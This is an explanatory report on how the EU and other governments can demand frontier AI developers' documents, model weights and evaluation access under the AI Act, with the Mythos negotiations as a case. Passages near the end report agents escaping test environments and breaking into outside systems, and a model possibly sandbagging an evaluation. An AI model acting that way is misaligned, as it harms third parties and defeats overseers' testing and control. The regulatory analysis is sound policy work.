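# Foreign government access to frontier AI developers' model weights and safety data

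## What AI developers hold and what counts as access

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds some of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI in the United States. It holds the files that make up its models, the results of its tests on them, and records of its safeguards and accidents. Governments in other countries want parts of that material so they can supervise products sold to their citizens, defend their own networks and investigate crimes. Some also have domestic AI companies that would benefit from it. Which governments count as foreign depends on where the developer is based. The European Union is a foreign authority to Anthropic, and the United States is one to a developer in Paris or Hangzhou.

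In spring 2026 the European Union sought access to Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic had previewed it in April but let only vetted institutions use it because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. By May the European Commission, the EU's executive, had held four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, did not answer directly. Late that month Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Negotiations over the type and scope of access lasted months and were complicated by White House restrictions on foreign use of the model. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos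 months after model's release* (2026). The agency did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1.

"Access" in that announcement could mean that ENISA's staff can send prompts to the model, that they can study its inner workings, or something in between. The parties were also negotiating how much of European systems Anthropic could see while the agency used the model, which Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* listed among the open terms in June.

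### The material

A right to see one kind of material does not include a right to see the others. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed what a developer might show outside testers and found that most of it is secret for both commercial and security reasons. Safety documentation means a developer's records of risks, safeguards, security measures and incidents.

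| Material | What it contains | Why the developer keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that the model learned in training, including checkpoints (versions saved along the way) | Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy |
| Source code | The programs that train and run the model, and the software that lets it use tools | A competitor could adopt years of engineering choices directly |
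| Training records | Datasets, filtering rules and training settings | Competitors could replicate the methods for selecting data and for safety training, as Charnock and colleagues warn |
| Evaluation data | Tasks, answer keys, transcripts and results from tests of the model | A leaked answer key spoils a test, and transcripts may hold hazardous detail, for instance about specific pathogens |
| Safety documentation: risks and safeguards | Risk assessments, filter designs and thresholds, prompts that have defeated the filters | Attackers could use the exact settings to get round the safeguards |
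| Safety documentation: security plans | Who can reach the weights, on which machines, past which controls | A thief could plan a break-in from them |
| Safety documentation: incident logs | Records of failures, misuse and breaches | They can expose customers' data, unrepaired weaknesses and grounds for a lawsuit |

After a leak, a developer can write a new answer key or change a filter threshold that an attacker has learned, but it cannot recall its weights. People also remember what they read in documents. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who reviews several companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

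Weights are also easy to move. Developers seldom publish the size of their newest models, so take a round figure of one trillion parameters (the individual numbers), with two bytes of storage for each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

At eight bits to a byte, the file is 16 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second moves it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. A one-gigabit line needs about four and a half hours. Overheads slow real transfers somewhat, but compressing each parameter to one byte halves the file and therefore the transfer time. Even the full 2 terabytes fits on a pocket-sized drive.

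Running the copy takes more equipment. An operator needs 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold 2 terabytes in working memory, plus some more for the computation itself. Most governments could easily afford these chips, though they would be a serious purchase for a small company. These figures cover only transport and storage. Anyone who wants the file must first get past the developer's controls or get the developer's permission.

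### From reading a document to holding a copy

Reading a document is the shallowest form of access in technical terms, but it can be very informative. An expert may well learn more from a full set of internal test transcripts than from a week of questioning the model. Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model, access to the model, and the time allowed for the work as separate dimensions.

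An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. With API access, an outsider sends inputs to the model on the developer's servers and receives its outputs, but the weights stay on those servers. Evaluators call this black-box access because they cannot see what happens inside the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that American frontier models normally remain in the United States while customers around the world use their capabilities. Export law developed around discrete transfers of identifiable things, and lawyers have not settled how it applies to this kind of access. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, each act of running the model, or the capability itself.

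Safeguards-off access uses the same kind of connection, but to a version of the model without the public version's filters and refusals. Charnock and colleagues class it as black-box because the outsider still sees only outputs. For a government, though, it differs from public access more than that label suggests. A tester needs such a version to find out what the model can do once someone defeats its filters, and a dishonest tester could use it for a cyberattack.

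The next level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme is grey-box access, which gives an evaluator a partial view of the model's internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, the scores the model uses to pick its next word or word fragment, or might fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and architecture, so even this partial view can reveal design secrets.

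White-box access lets evaluators work with all of the model's internals. They can observe and alter activations, the signals inside the model as it processes an input, and can use gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would change the result. They can find hidden behaviour that questioning alone misses. This access also makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model and, in some cases, recover some of its parameters. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and having evaluators work on the premises or through a special interface.

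The term also has a narrower meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, defines white-box access as possession of the weights, checkpoints and training data. A law or contract that promised "white-box access" without defining it could therefore mean either an inspection on the developer's machines or delivery of the files. It is safer to assume the broader meaning, access to the internals whether or not a copy leaves the developer, unless the text specifies otherwise.

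Charnock and colleagues' scale does not include holding a copy of the weights, which differs from the preceding forms of access because the developer can no longer end it. A company can close an API account, or log what an inspector does and shut the session down. Once a government has the weights on its own machines, it can query the model, examine its internals and train it to stop refusing requests, for as long as it likes and without being monitored.

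Most third-party evaluations are limited to black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had about a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, compared with the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers treats as appropriate for most tests. They found no developer that had disclosed more than broad outlines of its training data, and no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model. They relied on public information, so they may have missed undisclosed arrangements.

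Their proposal bundles the dimensions into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including safeguards-off versions | Outline of training topics, list of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds grey-box tools | Adds the methods behind the internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds white-box tools | Adds full test reports and transcripts, detailed make-up of the datasets | More than 20 business days |

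Practice has changed since January, at least on paper. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and technical documentation, depending on the assessment. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, which would be white-box work by outsiders on a closed model. But OpenAI keeps a good deal of control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo over security risks or intellectual property, and that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. A foreign authority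 that requests access without the power to compel it should not expect better terms than the assessors OpenAI chose.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

A government that does not want to rely on a company's voluntary cooperation needs legal power over it. International lawyers distinguish three kinds of legal power: jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make a rule that applies to someone; jurisdiction to adjudicate, a court's power to hear the case; and jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel obedience or punish disobedience.

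Making a rule for a foreign company is easier than enforcing it. A state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do anywhere. Under the effects doctrine, it may also regulate conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect at home. When a developer trains a model in California and sells its use in Germany, the sale takes place partly in Germany, so the EU hardly needs the effects doctrine to regulate it. The EU has a weaker claim to regulate the training, and a still weaker claim to regulate a model that the company offers to nobody in Europe. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, observes that most of the controversy over the doctrine concerns economic effects, because business in one country can affect many others. He adds that the same principles govern the EU's powers over outsiders, although the EU is not a state.

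States can generally enforce their laws only within their own borders. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014) states that the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy a US judgment, even where its court had authority over the parties and its law applied to them. One country's officers may investigate inside another only with that country's consent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes acknowledged this difficulty in 1911, when he wrote that a state may punish someone for harm caused from outside "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

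Regulators most readily put pressure on a company by threatening its access to their market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's availability in the EU and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It had no such powers during the spring talks over Mythos. Even now, threatening to exclude a model has little effect if its developer does not want to sell it in Europe, although a developer with other products there still has something to lose.

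A state can seize a company's local assets if the company will not pay. It can also summon and question local staff, but a sales office may have nobody with access to the weights. If the weights themselves are stored on a server inside the country, officials can in principle seize the server, and then only encryption would prevent them from copying the weights.

A state without any of these needs help from the developer's home state, the country whose law governs its headquarters. Oxman notes that courts sometimes compel people to produce evidence for foreign proceedings but rarely apply another country's administrative, criminal or tax laws. A foreign court seeking a document is therefore more likely to succeed than a foreign regulator trying to collect a fine. The home state may also refuse to help, or forbid the company to cooperate. Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed US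 government permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. In a letter on 12 June, the US Commerce Department formally required a licence before any foreign person could have access to Mythos 5.

### Requests, gifts and theft

A legal request is one that a rule obliges the developer to answer, even if that rule is hard to enforce. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, sent its first binding requests for information under the EU's AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office asked for information about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, among other things, but did not ask for a model.

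Voluntary sharing requires the developer's consent, so the developer sets the terms and can stop. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was among the first outside the United States to examine the original Mythos. By September there were reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give it new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Public evidence suggests that ENISA's access to Mythos is also voluntary. But Anthropic made its offer after the EU lobbied for it, and the Commission's new powers took effect while the two sides were still talking, so Anthropic may have been under some pressure to consent.

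Theft needs neither consent nor jurisdiction, and it is the hardest of the three to document. Hoefer mentions reporting that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that this partly prompted the American restrictions, but the account has a single source, and Anthropic says that officials never raised the issue with it. Even if the report is right, using a model without permission is very different from taking its weights. Lawful access also increases the risk of theft, because every authority that receives a copy of the weights or a sensitive file is another place to steal it from.

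What happens to material after a government obtains it depends partly on whether that government has a developer to give it to. A state-linked developer is an AI developer that a state partly owns, finances, directs or can legally oblige to assist it. A company in which a public investment bank holds a small stake qualifies, and so does a wholly private company under a law that compels it to help the security services. The definition is deliberately broad and covers American and European companies as well as Chinese ones. Ownership and subsidies tend to leave a public record, while informal direction may leave none. In the EU's case, an EU body may request the material while a member state's government backs the developer. A tie of this kind shows that a state has a possible recipient and perhaps a motive, but it does not show that anything has passed between them.

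## Documents the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep records of how they built and tested their general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission can ask for those records, and for further answers, without accessing the model itself. How much a company has to document depends mainly on how much computing power it used. The Commission's overview of the rules counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU, and its developer has more duties. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

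### Records that developers must keep

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on its training, testing and evaluation results, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The developer has to hand over this file only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Annex XI to the AI Act sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data sources and the computing power used. A competitor that obtained the file could learn the size of a closed model.

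Article 53 also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence must still provide both, but it need not keep the technical file unless the model has systemic risk.

Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for the authorities. A Californian or Chinese company that complies therefore already has some of its paperwork in the EU, where officials can enforce a demand for it.

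The more sensitive documents concern models with systemic risk. Mishcon's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out that developers must evaluate these models, document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. To show it has met these duties, a developer needs risk assessments, test results, incident logs and some account of its security.

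### Reports under the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the form of these records fairly open, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

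Signatories of the Code with systemic-risk models send the AI Office two kinds of document without being asked. One is a safety and security framework, which describes how the company will assess and limit its models' risks. The company must submit it within five business days of confirming it. The other is a report on each model, due by the time the model goes on the market, although the Code allows a short delay in some cases. The report covers the risk assessment, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

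The company may redact parts of a model report only where a national security law that applies to it requires it to. If the US government placed an American developer's cyber evaluation results under such a law, the developer could withhold them from the EU and still comply with the Code.

The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to make a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of the model's weights. It has ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report may contain little detail because the company may not yet know what happened, so the Code also requires updates and a final report.

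### Requests for information and fines

When these papers do not answer its questions, the Commission can send a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A company may therefore have to write new explanations as well as hand over existing files. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must:

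- state its legal basis and its purpose
- specify the information required
- set a deadline
- indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first but does not have to. The Act's scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise on systemic risk, can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its work.

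Under Article 91, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so. Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said in advance that requests would become mandatory in August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first requests were nonetheless titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the Act, Mondaq explains, a simple request is optional for companies with certain AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, and they risk a fine only if they answer incorrectly. Article 91, which governs general-purpose models, does not provide for optional requests.

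The Commission may be more lenient in practice than the law requires. If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires the Commission to ask twice.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion:

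€10,000,000,000 × 0.03 = €300,000,000.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million ceiling applies, and it can be harsh. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of it. The calculation uses the previous year's turnover, which gives a fast-growing developer some relief.

Before the European Commission can fine a company, it must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, gives the Commission five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for documents restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

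A developer could choose to pay the fine rather than disclose a secret. But refusal might also lead the Commission to conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92, and in serious cases the Commission can restrict the model's availability.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on Monday, 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

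Euractiv reports that Virkkunen asked makers of the most advanced models how they protected their computer systems and physical infrastructure to stop people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored models after release. Some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

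More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had either not published the required summary of their training content or not answered the Commission's informal enquiries. Euractiv and Mondaq give this figure for the copyright requests, whereas Arab48 reports that the Commission is reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mätzler writes that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which may explain the difference. His account suggests that the companies all received the same basic request and that some received an extra part.

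Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission did not name them, and there is no public indication of which questions they received. Those that publish their weights may plausibly have received the copyright questions, since the open-source exemption does not cover the training summary. The AI Office did intend to supervise Chinese firms. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and gave OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as examples.

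At first the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. By October, press reports such as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* were naming both companies. Both had had accidents with their models that summer. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, attributes the requests to these incidents and adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

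That account probably merges two rounds of questions. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match those of August, and the incident questions seem to have come later. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies. She also said that on 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe.

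Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A demand for documents is of little use in such a case, because a developer with no record of an incident can answer honestly and still leave the Commission uninformed. The developer would risk a fine only if it had been negligent.

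The two companies may also have a legal objection. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude records of accidents during the testing of unreleased ones. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply in the test phase, but do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But that duty falls on companies that have put a systemic-risk model on the market, and it is debatable whether it extends to their next, unreleased one. This matters for access because a developer's newest secrets usually concern unreleased models.

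Virkkunen's later remarks suggest that the October step was less formal than the investigation Punto Informatico describes. She told ECO that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. As of early December, the Commission appears not to have fined any recipient or opened a formal proceeding against one.

### Who else may read the documents

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who helps to apply it to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page describes this duty in similar terms. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must store it securely. The text adopted in 2024 also requires them to delete the data once they no longer need it. An official who passed a developer's trade secrets to a favoured domestic company would breach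 these rules.

National authorities can obtain confidential papers too. They can ask a developer directly for its technical documentation, or go through the AI Office if they are investigating a high-risk AI system (such as one used in hiring) and cannot get the information they need about the model inside it. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, according to a copy of *Article 75, EU AI Act* that predates the July 2026 amendments. The receiving authority has the same duty of confidentiality as the AI Office, even if its government backs a competitor.

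Under Article 78 of the 2024 text, the Commission and the member states may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary and complies with the relevant international and trade agreements, and if the other country has a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The article does not require anyone to get the developer's permission or notify it. Information an American company gives the Commission could in principle reach a regulator in a country where the company does no business.

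### When a competitor's papers are in the file

A company that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may belong to a competitor. Suppose that the Commission suspects developer A of guarding its model weights badly. To show what good practice looks like, it adds to A's file a description of the security at developer B, a competitor. Articles 8 and 9 of the European Commission's implementing regulation determine who can read it:

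1. The Commission tells B that others may get access to its papers. It can require B to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a censored version. If B does not do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.
2. The Commission sends A its preliminary findings. Before that moment, A has no right to see the file.
3. A itself receives every document that the findings mention, with B's secrets blacked out.
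4. A names a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. Under terms that the Commission sets, they may read all the documents on the file without redactions.
5. These outsiders may not pass the contents to A or to anyone else who has not signed the terms. They may use what they read only for this case or for related proceedings under the AI Act.

Within a week of getting access, the outside readers can ask the Commission to give A a redacted version of a further document or to admit more outside readers. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, when A could not otherwise defend itself properly. It first asks for B's consent, and if B refuses, the Commission decides. The Commission also withholds from A's side its own internal documents and those of national authorities and the scientific panel.

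CCIA Europe, a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, objected to these rules when they were still a draft. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called the access "overly broad and disproportionate" and warned that it could expose source code and sensitive trade secrets. CCIA Europe wanted access limited to people who needed to know and thought the Commission had too much discretion over redactions.

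The association's concern about how many people could see a secret is reasonable, because "limited" does not specify a number. But it listed its demand for narrower access under procedural fairness and rights of defence, even though narrower access would make it harder for A, the company under investigation, to defend itself. Without B's full document, A cannot check whether the Commission has described it fairly or whether B's situation is comparable. Any developer could be in A's position or B's, so the industry's interest in secrecy is less uniform than the submission suggests.

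In exceptional circumstances, the final text lets the Commission withhold a document even from the outside readers, or redact parts of it, if the likely harm to B outweighs A's need for it. The Commission can also make the outside readers view sensitive papers on its premises, which is probably the most useful protection for something like a security plan.

The weakest protection concerns what the readers remember. They cannot be employees of A when the Commission sets the terms, but the regulation does not forbid them to work for A, or another company in the same market, afterwards. If they take such a job during the investigation or within three years of its end, both they and A must tell the Commission. They must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the papers and will keep the contents secret. That may be enough for a lawyer, who is already bound by professional secrecy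 rules. But a security engineer who has studied B's defences and then designs A's cannot easily put that knowledge aside, and B would struggle to prove that the engineer had used it.

Under the regulation, experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. Article 8 contains no equivalent requirement for experts chosen by A, so B depends on what the Commission writes into the terms of disclosure.

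If the Commission decides that information B claimed as confidential may be disclosed, B has one week to object. If B objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information no sooner than a week after notifying B. CCIA Europe had asked for extensions where the documents were numerous or complex, but the final text kept the one-week limit. A general clause lets the Commission extend time limits it has set itself, but this may not help B because the one-week limit is set by the regulation. CCIA Europe was partly successful for companies in A's position. It had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and the minimum rose from 14 days in the draft to 21.

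## European Union access to the model itself

A developer's documents record what its staff tested and noticed. The European Commission may need to test the model itself to check those records or look for something the staff missed. Article 92 of the AI Act has let it demand access since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page. The practical rules are in Articles 2 to 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which also sets the rules on who may read the Commission's files. These articles took effect on 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, and allow the Commission to ask for access to model weights.

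### When the Commission can demand access

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation:

- to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the scientific panel has sent a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model

The Commission can demand access to any general-purpose model to check compliance, but it has to ask for information first. To investigate systemic risks, it can demand access only to the most capable models, but it doesn't have to request information beforehand. CCIA Europe wanted the regulation to say that model access is a last resort. That is already roughly true of compliance checks, but for systemic risks the change would have added a condition that Article 92 does not contain, although the Commission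 may still request only data that is strictly necessary.

Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but it does not need the Board's agreement. A member state that backs one of the developer's competitors would presumably learn of the planned evaluation this way, though Article 92 does not entitle it to the results.

As with a request for information, the AI Office may start with a structured dialogue, here about the developer's internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. During the dialogue, the Commission may learn that it needs less access than it thought, and the developer can explain which kinds of access would endanger its weights.

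If the Commission goes ahead, it must give its reasons for requesting access and include the same formal details as in a request for information, such as the legal basis and a deadline. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as withholding documents.

A developer that refuses access could also have its model kept off the market. Article 5 of the regulation lets the Commission do this even before it opens formal proceedings, if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health. A refusal without such a risk would not be enough. CCIA Europe objected that the Act allows these interim measures only against AI systems, not the models inside them, but the Commission kept the clause. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation authorises officials to enter a developer's premises and take access by force.

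### What an access decision can cover

Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation requires the Commission to specify in a formal decision how the developer must provide access, to which components and by when. The decision may include:

- access through an API
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define
- access to source code
- access to model weights
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
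- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use, which would presumably let evaluators read and alter the model's internal signals

The list is open-ended. Access may include every level that the developer's own employees have, and the Commission can go beyond that. Some employees at a frontier developer can run the model without its filters, so the Commission could probably demand the same access, although the regulation does not name it. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, had asked for an explicit right to test the model with and without its safeguards. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

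It is less clear whether the Commission could demand access to an unreleased model, because of the same dispute that affects requests for records of accidents in testing. The Act exempts work done before a model goes on the market, but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions.

The access a developer provides must be free of constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission's decision may set minimum requirements for latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work it can do in a given time). The regulation does not say how long an evaluation should last. Uuk wanted the period to depend on the model's complexity and risk, but the Commission left it to each decision.

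### Whether the developer must hand over a copy

The regulation refers to "access to model weights" and never to a copy of them. An evaluator could have such access through a session on the developer's servers. The Commission could also claim that access means receiving the file.

Several provisions fit the narrower reading better. Article 92 provides for access to a model "through" technical means and tools, which sounds more like working with the model than receiving a copy of it. The rules on latency, throughput and hosting infrastructure would be of little use if the Commission intended to run the model on its own computers. The comparison with employees also supports this reading, because a developer with good security lets few or none of its staff download the weights.

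Other provisions might allow the Commission to obtain a copy of the weights. Suppose the Commission wants to train the model further on dangerous biological questions, to find out how much it could help an attacker, without showing the developer those questions. It might argue that it has to do the work on its own machines, and that a refusal to deliver the weights would materially impede the evaluation. Article 14 of the regulation provides for sending "documents or any other information" to the Commission digitally. Article 7 mentions source code as something a company may submit this way when answering preliminary findings, but neither article mentions weights.

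On balance, the words "access to model weights" do not by themselves oblige a developer to hand over a copy. The Commission would have to specify delivery as the means of access and justify that choice. It is hard to predict whether the EU courts would annul a decision requiring delivery, because Article 2 requires only that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

A developer can challenge a Commission decision in court, but under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union the challenge does not suspend the decision unless the judges order it. A developer could therefore have to deliver its weights before the court ruled, and winning a year later would be worth little. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that developers had no way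 to contest the terms of access before they had to comply.

The regulation does not say where an evaluation takes place, whether evaluators may take away extracts such as recordings of the model's activations, or who makes sure that nobody copies the weights during an inspection. If the Commission received a copy of the weights, it would have to delete that copy once it was no longer needed, but the developer has no stated right to verify the deletion.

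### What changed after the draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. PPC Land quotes the draft at length, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises it. The table compares these accounts and the comments received with the text the Commission adopted in July.

| Issue | Draft | Final text |
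|---|---|---|
| General limit on access | None stated | Access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation |
| Employee-level access | May include all levels that employees have | May include all those levels and go beyond them |
| Logging of the Commission's access | Commission may require the developer to "disable and remove" it | Commission may require the developer to "disable" it |
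| Objections to experts | No procedure | Developer may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' contracts | With the developer, over the previous 12 months | With any AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months |
| Experts' declaration of interest | Not required | Required |

The general limit is weaker than critics had requested. AI & Partners proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The Actuarial Association of Europe asked for a similar clarification in its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026), because the draft had "no explicit upper bound". Actuaries were interested because insurers and pension funds use these models and remain responsible for the results. The Commission chose "appropriate" instead. Access can be appropriate without being the least intrusive option, so a developer that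 offers a less intrusive alternative has a weaker argument than it would have had under "necessary".

The practical difference may be small, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law that binds the Commission whatever the regulation says. The regulation's preamble also cites proportionality as a reason for requiring the Commission to specify the means of access. However, the change to employee-level access works against developers. They could have read the draft as limiting the Commission to what their own staff can do, and the final text rules out that reading.

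CCIA Europe also got part of what it wanted on real-time information sharing. The draft let the Commission decide how developers would share this information through an API, and the association wanted developers to have a say. Under the final Article 14, the Commission may invite the developer to propose other methods first, but it does not have to.

### Does access to weights go beyond Article 92?

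An implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but cannot add powers to it. CCIA Europe argued that the draft regulation did add powers. It read Article 92, which provides for access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools", as making the API the normal method. The draft, it said, gives the Commission practically unlimited access to the model.

The association's quotation from Article 92 leaves out the clause's final words, "including source code". Those words show that the EU's legislators expected some evaluations to go beyond API access. Weights are not source code, but Article 92 grants access to the model, and the weights are its main part. It would be odd if the Commission could not examine the model's weights but could read the program that runs it.

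CCIA Europe has a better case on hosting infrastructure and employee-level access. A developer's employees may be able to see other models, customers' data and internal discussions, none of which belong to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Article 2 offers some protection because it obliges developers to provide the elements of that model needed for the evaluation, so a developer could reasonably refuse to open unrelated systems. Only the EU courts can settle how far the power goes, and no developer appears to have brought a case yet.

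On whether the Commission needs the weights, Uuk argued that some systemic risks cannot be found through an API. He cited METR's preliminary evaluation of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. METR wrote that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. METR also said it had limited access to information needed to interpret the results.

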